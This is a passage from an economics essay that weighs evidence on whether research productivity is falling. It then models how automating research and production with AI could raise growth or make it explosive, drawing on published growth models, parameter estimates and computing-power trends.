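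A more basic objection is to measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the paper, accepts that research is becoming harder by this standard but asks why it should be the benchmark. Measured instead by the number of transistors each researcher adds per chip, chip research became far more productive. Density rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher in 2014 was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as a researcher in 1971.

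The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole. The US estimates of β are well above 1, so even gains of a fixed absolute size take increasing effort. The figures for drugs and diseases do not use percentage growth, and most of them also fall steeply. In any case, percentages are the right unit for asking whether incomes can keep growing by 2 percent a year.

### The assumption of balanced growth

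A common shortcut estimates β by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of technology. This works if λ is 1 and growth is balanced, but can be far off otherwise. Research effort on corn seeds grew by 7.8 percent a year while research productivity fell by 9.9 percent, so the shortcut would understate β by about a fifth. For cotton seeds, where yield growth sped up, it would overstate β by about 70 percent. Estimating β from the decline in research productivity, as Bui does, avoids this error when λ is 1.

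The formula r × n also depends on the assumption that an economy eventually settles into balanced growth. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, ask whether this happens when β is high. In their model, some knowledge becomes obsolete in every period. If knowledge rises above its balanced path, discoveries can become so hard that they no longer replace what is lost. Knowledge then falls below the path, discoveries become easy again, and knowledge rises back above the path.

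Such cycles seem unlikely at realistic parameter values. In the simplest case of the model, where the population is constant and research needs only people, the balanced path becomes unstable only if the share of knowledge lost in each period exceeds 2/β, which is about 65 percent for a β of 3.1. The paper describes the values behind its most complicated cycles as a theoretical stress test. I therefore see no strong reason here to abandon the balanced path as a guide to the long run.

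### Explanations other than rising difficulty

The measurements establish that research productivity has fallen, but deriving a β of 3.1 from them requires assuming that the advance of technology caused the whole decline. Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested this assumption by estimating how US firms' output of new knowledge depends on existing knowledge and research labour. If earlier discoveries had used up the best opportunities, more existing knowledge should have been associated with less new knowledge. They found that it was associated with more, and that the productivity of the best firms had risen over time.

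*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reports estimates of φ between 1.02 and 1.24, which put β between −0.02 and −0.24. In the work of Bloom and colleagues, φ is −2.1 and β is 3.1. Klüppel and Knott also argue that inventions as important as the internet, GPS and smartphones would not be so recent if ideas were running out.

They accept that aggregate research productivity has fallen and offer preliminary evidence that the cause is how research is organised. Universities now do more of the research, which may leave companies with more research than they can develop into products. Companies may also have become worse at managing research and development.

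I doubt that Klüppel and Knott's estimates can replace those of Bloom and colleagues. Taken literally, a β below zero means that even a constant research workforce produces explosive growth, so some other force must have been holding growth back. Research productivity still declined from year to year after Klüppel and Knott had accounted for knowledge and labour. Worse management could cause such a decline, but so could a depletion of opportunities shared by all firms. Almeida and colleagues report a duplication parameter of −0.1 from the same work, which would mean that firms discover more when they employ fewer researchers, and I find that hard to believe as a general rule.

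The organisational explanation also has to account for the size of the decline, since US research productivity halved about five times between the 1930s and the 2000s. If bad organisation were the only cause, it would have to waste about 97 percent of what the same effort would have achieved under the arrangements of the 1930s. It could more easily explain part of the decline, or a recent worsening. Almeida and colleagues cite an estimate by Liu and Ma that badly allocated research has lowered annual growth by about 0.68 percentage points since the 2000s, which is large compared with actual productivity growth.

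### Evidence from patents

The newest challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), uses far more data. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues linked patents to census records of all US private employers from 1977 to 2021 so they could examine separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. Bloom and colleagues observe only the combined result.

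Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell among listed companies but rose among all firms. Counts that give more weight to influential patents rose in both groups. A 1 percent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with a 0.26 percent increase in its patents at the start of the period and a 0.48 percent increase at the end. These estimates come from comparing each firm with itself over time and do not prove that the spending caused the patents.

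Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the most recent years. But the growth that patents did not explain declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas.

This weakens some of the earlier evidence. Listed companies' share of US patents fell from 63 to 55 percent over the period, and manufacturers' share fell from a majority to less than a third, so studies of those groups cover less and less of the innovation by American firms. Fort and colleagues also object that one can match any history of growth by choosing a different β for each sector and period, so a good fit is not evidence that β is the true cause.

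Rising patents per dollar contradict a positive β if each patent improves technology by the same percentage. If each patent instead adds the same absolute amount, they are compatible with any β up to 1, because the same absolute gain is a smaller percentage of a higher level. They would still conflict with a β of 3.1. But patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues note, and unpatented ideas may have become harder to find.

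The response of a firm's patents to its own spending is better evidence about λ than about β, since it measures what additional research adds at a given time. An economy-wide λ of about 0.5 would imply a β of about 1.5 for the United States if r is 0.32. I would not rely on that number, because two firms can both obtain patents while partly repeating each other's work.

Other researchers explain the problem by changes in who does research and how they work. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams. This supports the view that innovation is getting harder because inventors have more to learn before they reach the frontier. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that as research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it. That would lower average productivity only while the share of people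 doing research keeps rising.

Ang and Madsen's estimate comes closest to Romer's original assumption. Using data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010, they estimated a φ of 0.98, or a β of 0.02, after allowing for the growing variety of products.

I think β is probably above zero for the economy as a whole, but that an estimate of 3.1 overstates how much of the decline is due to the advance of technology. The difference would matter a great deal if research effort suddenly increased. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1, a permanent tenfold increase in effort would eventually raise technology to 2.1 times the level it would otherwise have reached. With a β of zero, technology would grow ten times as fast for as long as the increase lasted.

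## Automated research as a substitute for more researchers

Machines that do research could increase research effort tenfold, or keep increasing it steadily, without population growth. How much this speeds up technological progress depends on the share of research tasks machines can do and on how long the supply of machines keeps growing. The simplest case takes that supply as given, leaving aside for now that a richer economy can pay for more machines.

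### Dividing research into tasks

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira modeled production as a list of tasks. A person does each task until somebody finds a way to automate it, and from then on a machine can do it instead. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extended this model to research, where machines already help to analyse data, solve mathematical problems and sequence genomes. If f is the automated share of research tasks, research effort becomes

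R = machines^f × people^(1−f)

Suppose that research consists of ten equally important tasks and that machines do one of them, so f is 10 percent. Doubling the number of machines then raises research effort by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7 percent, while doubling the number of people raises it by 87 percent. (The full formula also contains a constant between 1 and 2, which depends on f.)

When the share of research tasks that machines do, f, is small, replacing a few people takes a great many machines. To raise research effort tenfold, a laboratory needs ten times as many machines if they do all the tasks, a hundred times as many if they do half, and ten billion times as many if they do a tenth.

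Automating a task raises research effort only if machines can put more work into each automated task than people put into each remaining task. Otherwise, it is better for people to keep doing the task.

In a competitive market, f also equals the machines' share of research spending, so one could estimate it from research budgets. A laboratory that spends 90 percent of its budget on people would have an f of about 10 percent.

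The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, meaning that enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. Aghion and colleagues themselves regard a σ below 1 as the more natural case, and it leads to much slower growth. In Zeira's model, growth and the share of income going to the owners of machines both rise as automation spreads. Both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, which is another reason for some caution.

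### Computing power and software quality

For AI, the number of machines in the formula is the amount of AI labour:

AI labour = computing power × software quality

Software quality here means how much research work a program does per unit of computing power. Doubling the number of chips allows twice as many copies of a program to run, and so does halving the computing power each copy needs to do the same work.

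Software has improved about as fast as the supply of chips has grown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, based on the computing power needed to match the text prediction of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

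Putting this number straight into the formula would be risky, because a program that is 700 times cheaper to train does not necessarily do 700 times as much research on the same chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. That range is too wide to yield a single rate of improvement.

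Multiplying the two quantities also hides a difference between them. More chips allow more copies of a program to run but add no new abilities, so if one copy cannot design an experiment, a million copies cannot either. Better software can do new kinds of task, which raises f as well as the amount of AI labour.

### A single jump in research effort

If automation causes a one-time tenfold jump in research effort, the effect on growth is large at first and then fades. The table assumes that technology initially grows by 1 percent a year, that β is 3.1 and λ is 1, and that, with or without the jump, research effort rises with a population growing by 0.7 percent a year.

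| Years after the jump | Yearly growth with the jump | Yearly growth without it | Technology compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | the same |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.45 times |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.64 times |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.86 times |
| In the long run | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.1 times |

The jump has only a level effect, and the growth rate is already falling back towards r × n during the first decade. People living through that decade might well believe that growth had become permanently faster.

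### A steadily growing supply of machines

The result changes if AI labour keeps growing. Call its yearly growth rate c. Research effort then grows at f × c + (1−f) × n, because machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. On a balanced growth path with λ = 1, technology grows at this rate divided by β:

growth of A = [f × c + (1−f) × n] / β

This is the semi-endogenous formula with a faster-growing research workforce. Machines can make up for slow population growth because c does not depend on birth rates.

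If software quality stays fixed and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, c is about 92 percent, expressed as the continuously compounded rate that the formula requires. With f at 10 percent, machines add 9.2 percentage points to the yearly growth of research effort and people add 0.6. Dividing the total by 3.1 gives technology growth of about 3.2 percent a year, about fourteen times the rate that population growth of 0.7 percent supports alone.

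The result is sensitive to both f and c:

| Automated share of research tasks | AI labour grows 1.2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 1.9% | 9.0% | 14.9% |

With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, automating 6 percent of research tasks would be enough for technology to grow 2 percent a year. There are two reasons to doubt that so little automation would suffice.

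An economy needs time to reach these rates. Starting from 1 percent, technology growth would take about 15 years to get halfway to 3.2 percent. By then, computing power would have grown more than 500,000-fold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit computing power.

If the expansion ends sooner, it gives another one-off gain. Growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years multiplies computing power by about 9,500. With f at 10 percent, that raises research effort only 2.5-fold and eventually raises the level of technology by 34 percent. If AI labour then stopped growing, long-run growth would be a tenth lower than if people still did all the research, because population growth would add labour to only nine tenths of the tasks.

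The other reason is that the β estimate of 3.1 is too low. It comes from research spending divided by wages, which misses most of the improvement in computers because a dollar spent on computing counts the same however much computing it buys. Aghion and colleagues note that the speed of the fastest computers rose by a factor of about 10^11 between the Second World War and 2016, while economic growth did not accelerate. If machines had done 10 percent of research tasks throughout, true research effort would have grown about 3.5 percentage points a year faster than measured, β would be about 5, and the forecast would fall from 3.2 percent to about 1.9 percent. The right correction is probably smaller, since computers did very little research in the 1950s, but it still lowers the forecast.

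### How fast computing power is growing

A growth factor of 2.5 a year matches the latest measurements, though these cover several different quantities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short statistical studies, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about 6-fold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

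Research depends on all the chips in use, both old and new. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that their total computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It tripled in 2025, and grew 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate.

Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. If AI agents do the research, the last column of the table may therefore be closer to current conditions than the middle one.

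These figures don't measure how much computing power goes into research, which can grow much faster than the total for a while. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about once a month. A year of such growth would multiply it by about 4,000, so it cannot last long. Like the rise in the share of people who work in research, this growth reflects a shift towards research, which ends once the share can rise no further.

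The automated share of tasks, f, is even harder to observe. Epoch AI found that in August 2026, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures count papers rather than tasks, so they do not measure f, but they suggest that it is rising quickly in mathematics.

### Three models and a forecast

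Almeida and colleagues concluded in January 2024 that explosive growth from AI was not imminent. They criticized most models for treating AI as a research tool without an equation for its progress, and they proposed three ways to include AI in the idea production function.

AI could reduce duplication by ruling out dead ends before anyone pursues them. In this version, λ rises with the logarithm of the stock of AI technology and has no upper limit, so growth accelerates forever if the number of researchers grows.

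Alternatively, AI could multiply the work of each researcher. In this case, AI has its own idea production function, in which other technology multiplies the work of AI researchers in turn.

Finally, AI may help researchers find and combine existing knowledge. The more AI technology there is relative to other technology, the more past discoveries contribute to new ones, which amounts to lowering β.

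The forecast relies mainly on the version in which AI multiplies researchers. Almeida and colleagues set β at 3.1 for general technology, based on estimates for the US economy, and at 0.4 for AI, based on estimates for semiconductors. They set λ at 0.8 in both fields and assume the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year. With these values, general technology grows by 1.6 percent a year in the long run and AI by 5.2 percent.

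Without AI, the same values would give 0.26 percent. AI therefore raises long-run growth sixfold in the model, although its creators present the model as grounds for scepticism. They stress that both growth rates remain proportional to the growth in the number of researchers. When they insert official US population projections, long-run technology growth falls from 0.8 percent to slightly below zero by the end of the century. Their equations do not allow a negative rate, because they assume that research always adds to the stock of ideas. In their simulation of the path to the long run, AI surges for about ten years and then slows, but general technology is still growing by 2.6 percent a year at the end.

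They judged an explosion unlikely because it occurred only for parameter values that they considered special, such as a negative β for AI. But that conclusion is sensitive to the β used for computer chips. In this model, growth settles down only if the product of the two β values exceeds the product of the two λ values. The baseline meets this condition, since the products are 1.24 and 0.64. However, it uses a β of 0.4 for computer chips, while Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is 0.2. With that estimate, the product of the β values falls to 0.62 and growth becomes explosive.

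The baseline also combines a λ of 0.8 with β values that Bloom and colleagues derived by assuming a λ of 1. Setting λ to 1 in both fields, with everything else unchanged, raises the long-run growth of general technology from 1.6 to 5.8 percent a year. On the other hand, the model assumes that each doubling of general technology doubles the effective research effort on AI, which seems generous. The model is better evidence that small changes in the parameters greatly affect its results than that an explosion is likely or unlikely.

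AI has since advanced much faster than the baseline suggests. At 5.2 percent a year, the 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that took seven years would have taken more than 120. This comparison is imperfect because 5.2 percent is a long-run rate and the model allows for an early surge. The larger problem is that the model leaves out computing power. Its only research inputs are technology and people. The number of people grows by 1 percent a year, while the computing power available to AI has been growing at least 2.5-fold a year.

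Almeida and colleagues also set aside the full automation of research, on the grounds that an AI able to replace all human labour existed only in science fiction, and wrote that fundamental contributions to theory by an AI had "remained elusive". Less than three years later, mathematicians credited AI with substantial contributions to one preprint in seventeen. The claim that machines cannot do such work is therefore no longer a good enough argument against explosive growth.

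### When faster research narrows the search

So far, automation has changed only the amount of research, but it may also change which ideas researchers look for. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models innovation as the combination of existing ideas, which may lie close together or far apart. Thomas Edison, for example, combined his light bulb with the established idea of a gas distribution network to arrive at electric lighting for homes. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but combining them successfully adds more to knowledge.

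Firms in the model do research using the same task formula as above and choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. AI makes every combination easier, and distant ones the most, which encourages ambitious projects. But AI also helps competitors make the next innovation sooner, which ends a successful firm's profit.

Competition discourages firms from combining distant ideas because a distant combination opens up more opportunities for others, which makes the firm that achieves the breakthrough more likely to be replaced. If competition affected all projects equally, it would not discourage these combinations. Without the added risk of replacement, more automation in Bazzichi and colleagues' model always leads firms to combine more distant ideas.

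In the main simulation, the distance between combined ideas grows until AI does about 80 percent of research tasks and then shrinks. Knowledge growth keeps rising even then, because more frequent discoveries make up for their smaller size. In another simulation, where breakthroughs add more knowledge and create more opportunities for rivals, the distance peaks at about 25 percent automation, while knowledge growth rises until about 70 percent automation and then falls.

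The slowdown is small, however. Solving the model's equations with the values from that simulation puts growth at nearly full automation about 5 percent below its peak and several times higher than with almost no automation. The values are illustrative, not estimated from data, so the simulation shows that more AI in research can reduce growth but gives little reason to expect a large loss.

Aghion and colleagues had described a harsher version of the same problem. If machines can do one step of each innovation but people must do another, innovations may replace one another so quickly that nobody can profit from the human step. Firms would then stop paying for it, and growth would fade.

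Evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. A study by Hao and co-authors, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, examined scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the difference in publication rates probably overstates AI's effect on their output. Hill and Stein found that AI broadened the range of topics in biology. After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, research increased more on proteins whose structure had been unknown than on those that scientists already understood.

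## When feedback from automation outweighs rising difficulty

When machines can do research, better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines improve technology further. Whether growth stabilizes or keeps accelerating depends on how much additional research each improvement pays for, compared with how much harder it makes the next one.

People once filled the role that machines would fill in this loop. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains the historical acceleration in world output growth with the loop Kremer had modeled, in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. Growth took more than six thousand years, from about 5000 BC to 1400, to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then about five hundred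 years to reach 3 percent. The demographic transition broke the loop around 1880, when higher output stopped leading to faster population growth. AI that can replace people in both production and research would restore the loop, because firms with more money buy more machines.

### A model in which output pays for machines

To see how strong the loop is, start with production. Output depends on technology, capital (which includes all machines) and people:

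output = A × capital^(1−s) × people^s

Here s is the labour share left in production, the fraction of income that production workers earn. It is about 0.6 today. If machines take over a fraction f_Y of the tasks that people now do in production, then

s = 0.6 × (1 − f_Y)

so automating 40 percent of these tasks lowers s to 0.36.

Suppose that the economy invests a constant share of its output. On a balanced growth path, capital then grows as fast as output, and the production function gives

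growth of output = n + (growth of A) / s

A 1 percent improvement in technology therefore eventually raises output per person by 1/s percent. This is more than 1 percent because some of the extra output becomes extra capital. The gain grows as the role of people in production shrinks, from 1.7 percent when s is 0.6 to 2.8 percent when s is 0.36.

Now let machines do a share f_A of research tasks, and let research use a constant share of all capital. Research machines then grow as fast as output, while the number of human researchers grows at rate n. Weighting the two by their shares of the tasks gives

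growth of R = n + f_A × (growth of A) / s

With λ = 1, steady growth requires research effort to grow β times as fast as technology. Setting the right-hand side equal to β times the growth of A and solving for that growth gives

growth of A = n / (β − f_A/s)

Without automation, technology grows at the familiar rate n/β. With automation, each 1 percent gain in technology still makes research harder by β percent, but it also raises research effort by f_A/s percent, so population growth has to offset only the difference. Le Van and colleagues find a similar effect in their model, where capital and research together amplify the influence of population growth on productivity.

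The table shows the result for n = 0.7 percent and β = 3.1:

| Research tasks automated | Production tasks automated | Labour share left (s) | Technology growth, percent a year | Growth of income per person, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.36 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
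| 100% | 45% | 0.33 | 10 | 30 |

Income grows faster than technology because capital accumulates too, which the simplest model leaves out.

Automating every research task only about doubles growth if production stays as it is. Production still relies on people, so output grows slowly, as does the supply of research machines it pays for. In a review of the theoretical literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) also concluded that automating research alone may not transform growth, whereas automating production would.

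Close to the threshold, small differences in automation have large effects. Raising the share of production tasks that are automated from 40 to 45 percent eventually makes technology grow almost five times as fast. Reaching such high rates takes a long time, however, because below the threshold the growth rate can rise by only about 0.7 percent of its current level each year. Starting from technology growth of 1 percent, an economy in the last row would need more than three centuries to get halfway to 10 percent, unless automation gave research a large initial boost.

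With research fully automated, β − f_A/s reaches zero when machines do about 46 percent of production tasks. Beyond that point, no balanced growth path exists. Each 1 percent gain in technology makes possible more additional research than the next 1 percent gain requires, so growth keeps accelerating and the model's solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derived that, in an economy where output depends only on technology and capital, growth is hyperbolic if the exponent on capital plus the returns to research, r, exceeds 1. If r is 0.32, the exponent on capital must be above 0.68, or equivalently, the labour share must be below 0.32. Full automation would easily meet this condition. If machines did all the work, a second copy of every factory and robot should double output, which makes the exponent 1. Economists call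 this the replication argument.

### Population growth and the threshold

Population growth, n, affects the growth rate below the threshold for an explosion, but the condition for crossing it, f_A/s > β, does not contain n. Doubling n from 0.7 to 1.4 percent would double every growth rate in the table but leave the threshold at 46 percent.

Proving that growth becomes infinite above the threshold is harder than deriving the balanced path. Aghion and colleagues had stated the condition for the case of a constant population, but Trammell found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) contains a shorter proof, which the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025.

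The proof replaces technology and capital with powers of themselves, chosen so that neither quantity slows its own growth and each grows only in response to the other. Combining the two equations gives a lower limit on how fast technology rises, and adding up the time each gain takes shows that the total time is finite if f_A/(s × β) is greater than 1. In the proof, this ratio is the "loop gain", the factor by which an improvement grows or shrinks on one trip through capital and back to technology. Wear and tear cannot prevent the explosion, because it rises only in proportion to the capital stock, while investment eventually rises faster. Jones adds that population growth would not change the core logic.

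Solving the same equations for different values of n gives nine cases, provided that production still needs some people:

| Population | Below the threshold | At the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Steady growth at n / (β − f_A/s) | Growth rate rises without limit, but technology is finite at every date | Explosive growth |
| Constant | Technology keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero | Steady exponential growth | Explosive growth |
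| Shrinking | Technology levels off | Technology levels off | Explosive growth if technology is already growing fast enough; otherwise it levels off |

At the threshold, a growing population has much the same effect as in Romer's model, and the growth rate takes a century or more to double.

When the population is shrinking, crossing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient for growth to accelerate, because the feedback has to make up for the lost workers as well as for rising difficulty. Suppose that machines do all research and half of production tasks, and that the population falls by 0.6 percent a year, the rate in the UN projections for the combined population of the United States, Western Europe, China and South Korea. Both n and β − f_A/s are then negative, and dividing n by β − f_A/s gives 2.6 percent. If technology is growing faster than that, with capital growing in step, growth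 accelerates without limit. If technology is growing more slowly, the decline in population outweighs the feedback and technology approaches a ceiling. An economy that automated slowly while its population shrank could therefore pass the threshold and still stagnate.

But the automated shares are unlikely to stay fixed. Trammell and Korinek point out that if wages rise and the cost of a robot does not, firms eventually find it profitable to replace workers, even if robots never improve. As long as machines that can do all work are possible at some price, slow growth alone could push an economy past the threshold. Wages would have to keep rising, though, and they may not if the population is shrinking.

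### Adding software and hardware

So far, a given amount of output always buys the same number of machines, and the machines never improve. Computers do get cheaper, and better programs get more work out of them. Davidson and colleagues, in a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, therefore model research on software and hardware separately from research on general technology. Each kind of research has its own automated share (f_S, f_H and f_A) and its own returns (r_S, r_H and r_A). Growth becomes explosive if

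f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A/(1−α) > 1

Here α is the share of income that capital earns before any further automation, so 1−α is the labour share of 0.6.

The condition is easiest to understand by following a 1 percent increase in AI labour through the economy. AI labour equals software quality times the computing power that a dollar buys times the number of dollars spent on computers, and each term of the condition is the percentage by which the initial increase raises AI labour again:

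| Work that AI does | How it leads to more AI labour | Contribution if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | The same chips do more work | r_S = about 1 |
| Hardware research | Each dollar buys more computing power | r_H = 5 |
| General research | Better technology raises output, which pays for more computers | r_A/(1−α) = (1/3.1)/0.6 = 0.54 |
| Production | Output rises directly and pays for more computers | 1 |

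If AI does 10 percent of hardware research, 1 percent more AI labour raises hardware research effort by 0.1 percent. With an r_H of 5, this eventually raises computing power per dollar by 0.5 percent, so the hardware loop increases AI labour by another 0.5 percent. The other loops also increase AI labour, so their effects add up. If a 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1 percent through all the loops combined, each round of increases is larger than the last.

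The software loop can run without new chips or a richer economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to "population growth for AI labor". Without efficiency gains or new chips, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and growth slows as it does with a constant human population.

 

Leaving out the software and hardware loops brings back the simpler model. The condition becomes f_Y + 0.54 × f_A > 1, and with research fully automated it again requires about 46 percent of production tasks. With all four loops, much less automation is enough. The contributions in the table add up to about 7.5, so automating one task in 7.5 everywhere, or 13 percent, reaches the threshold. The next table compares this with automation in only some kinds of work, and with a lower value for hardware:

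| Where AI does an equal share of tasks | Threshold with r_H = 5 | Threshold with r_H = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All research and production | 13% | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 28% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 39% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |
| General research and production | 65% | 65% |

The lower value corresponds to a β of 0.39 for computer chips, the top of the range that follows from Bui's figures. An r_H of 5 corresponds to the main estimate of β, which is 0.2.

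Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy that automates all software research and 5 percent of everything else. The four terms then sum to about 1.3, and the simulated economy reaches infinity within six years. Software contributes 1 of the 1.3, so this case depends heavily on r_S, the least certain of the three returns. The condition also assumes that abundant AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. However, the simulated result still holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

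### How reliable the hardware figure is

Hardware accounts for 5 of the 7.5 points, so the low thresholds depend mainly on the estimate of r_H. That estimate is based on transistor density, but the relevant quantity in the model is computing power per dollar. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computation halves roughly every 2.5 years, an improvement of about 28 percent a year, compared with 35 percent for density. If research effort grew equally fast in both cases, r_H would be about 4 instead of 5, and the threshold for hardware alone would rise from 20 to 25 percent.

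Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and no explosion followed. Perhaps machines did much less than 20 percent of the work. The estimate of r_H may also be too high, because estimates based on research spending miss most of the improvement in computers. If machines had done 10 percent of chip research throughout, and computing power per dollar had risen as fast as density, research effort would have grown by about 10 percent a year instead of 7. The same progress would then imply an r_H of about 3.4 and a threshold of 29 percent instead of 20.

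The hardware loop remains after all of these corrections. Even if r_H were only 1, automating 28 percent of tasks everywhere would be enough for feedback to outweigh rising difficulty. But 13 percent is too precise a figure to use as a warning threshold.

### Diminishing returns to research

The most direct criticism of these forecasts is Samuel Hammond's essay *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, which responds to Davidson's 2021 report and to Erdil and Besiroglu. Hammond expects AI to speed up science and growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that world output could ever grow by 30 percent a year for long. He relies partly on Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity is falling steeply, which would seem to undercut any forecast of self-reinforcing research.

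But the forecasts already include this finding. The r of 0.32 is 1 divided by 3.1, the value of β that measures the fall. If research did not get harder, β would be zero, and automating any share of research would be enough for an explosion. Because research does get harder, automation has to pass a threshold to cause an explosion, and the question is whether it can.

Hammond also objects that explosive growth depends on a "knife-edge" assumption, meaning that a parameter must have an exact value. But in the simplest model of growth through capital, only steady growth requires an exact value, an exponent of 1. A lower exponent gives stagnation and a higher one gives an explosion. Explosive growth requires a sum to be greater than 1, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's model any capital exponent between 0.68 and 1 satisfies that.

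A more serious version of the argument is that r itself will fall. Hammond expects it to trend from 0.32 towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, and compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, who are so plentiful that one more adds very little. The comparison is weak, because low wages for an abundant kind of worker are compatible with fast growth in total output. Trammell and Korinek observe that if newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages do not change once capital has caught up.

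Still, r could fall for other reasons, for example if technologies approach physical limits. With research fully automated and without the software and hardware loops, a lower r raises the share of production that machines must do:

| Returns to research (r) | Production tasks that must be automated |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0 | 100% |

Even in the last row, where research achieves nothing lasting, fully automated production would grow exponentially as machines built more machines. Falling returns would therefore make an explosion harder to start. They could also end one, because an economy above the threshold would drop below it once r fell far enough. Growth would surge and then slow, which is close to what Hammond expects.

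Hammond cites work by Thomas Philippon showing that total factor productivity has tended to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In the United States, that amount changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread. If this pattern holds, AI would raise the yearly amount, and the percentage growth rate would then decline again. But people did nearly all the research during the period Philippon studied, so the pattern gives no direct evidence about what a much larger research effort would achieve.

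### From single industries to the whole economy

Hammond argues that increasing returns in one business need not mean increasing returns for the whole economy. He gives the example of a pizzeria, which can invest its revenue in better ovens, sell more pizza and invest again. Eventually its customers want hamburgers, and an idea for making pizza may be useless for making those. As the number of products grows, research has to spread across them.

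This argument has little force against the r of 0.32, which comes from data on the whole US economy. If the growing variety of products made research less effective, the measured decline in research productivity already includes that effect. The argument applies more to hardware, where the r_H of 5 comes from a single industry. Cheaper computing power helps the rest of the economy only as far as AI can do the work there. In the general condition, f_Y and the other automated shares account for this, but hardware research can satisfy the condition with no automation anywhere else. The resulting explosion would at first be in computing power, and it would raise people's incomes only if computers could also produce the things people buy.

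### How many researchers can work at once

Estimates of the returns to research come from periods in which research effort grew by a few percent a year. Automation could make research effort double every year or faster, and the same returns may not apply at that pace. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that they probably do not.

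Doubling all of a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because the same process can be run twice. Doubling research inputs may not double research output, because discovering the same idea twice is worth no more than discovering it once. Standard models allow for some duplication by setting λ below 1, but they still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. In Trammell's hypothetical robot factory, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

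At any time, then, there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools raise the limit. A good simulator lets engineers test many designs in parallel, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets more of them work on one project. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and distinguishes three outcomes, depending on how fast it improves:

| Speed at which parallelization technology improves | Result of automating research |
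|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Explosive growth, as in the standard models |
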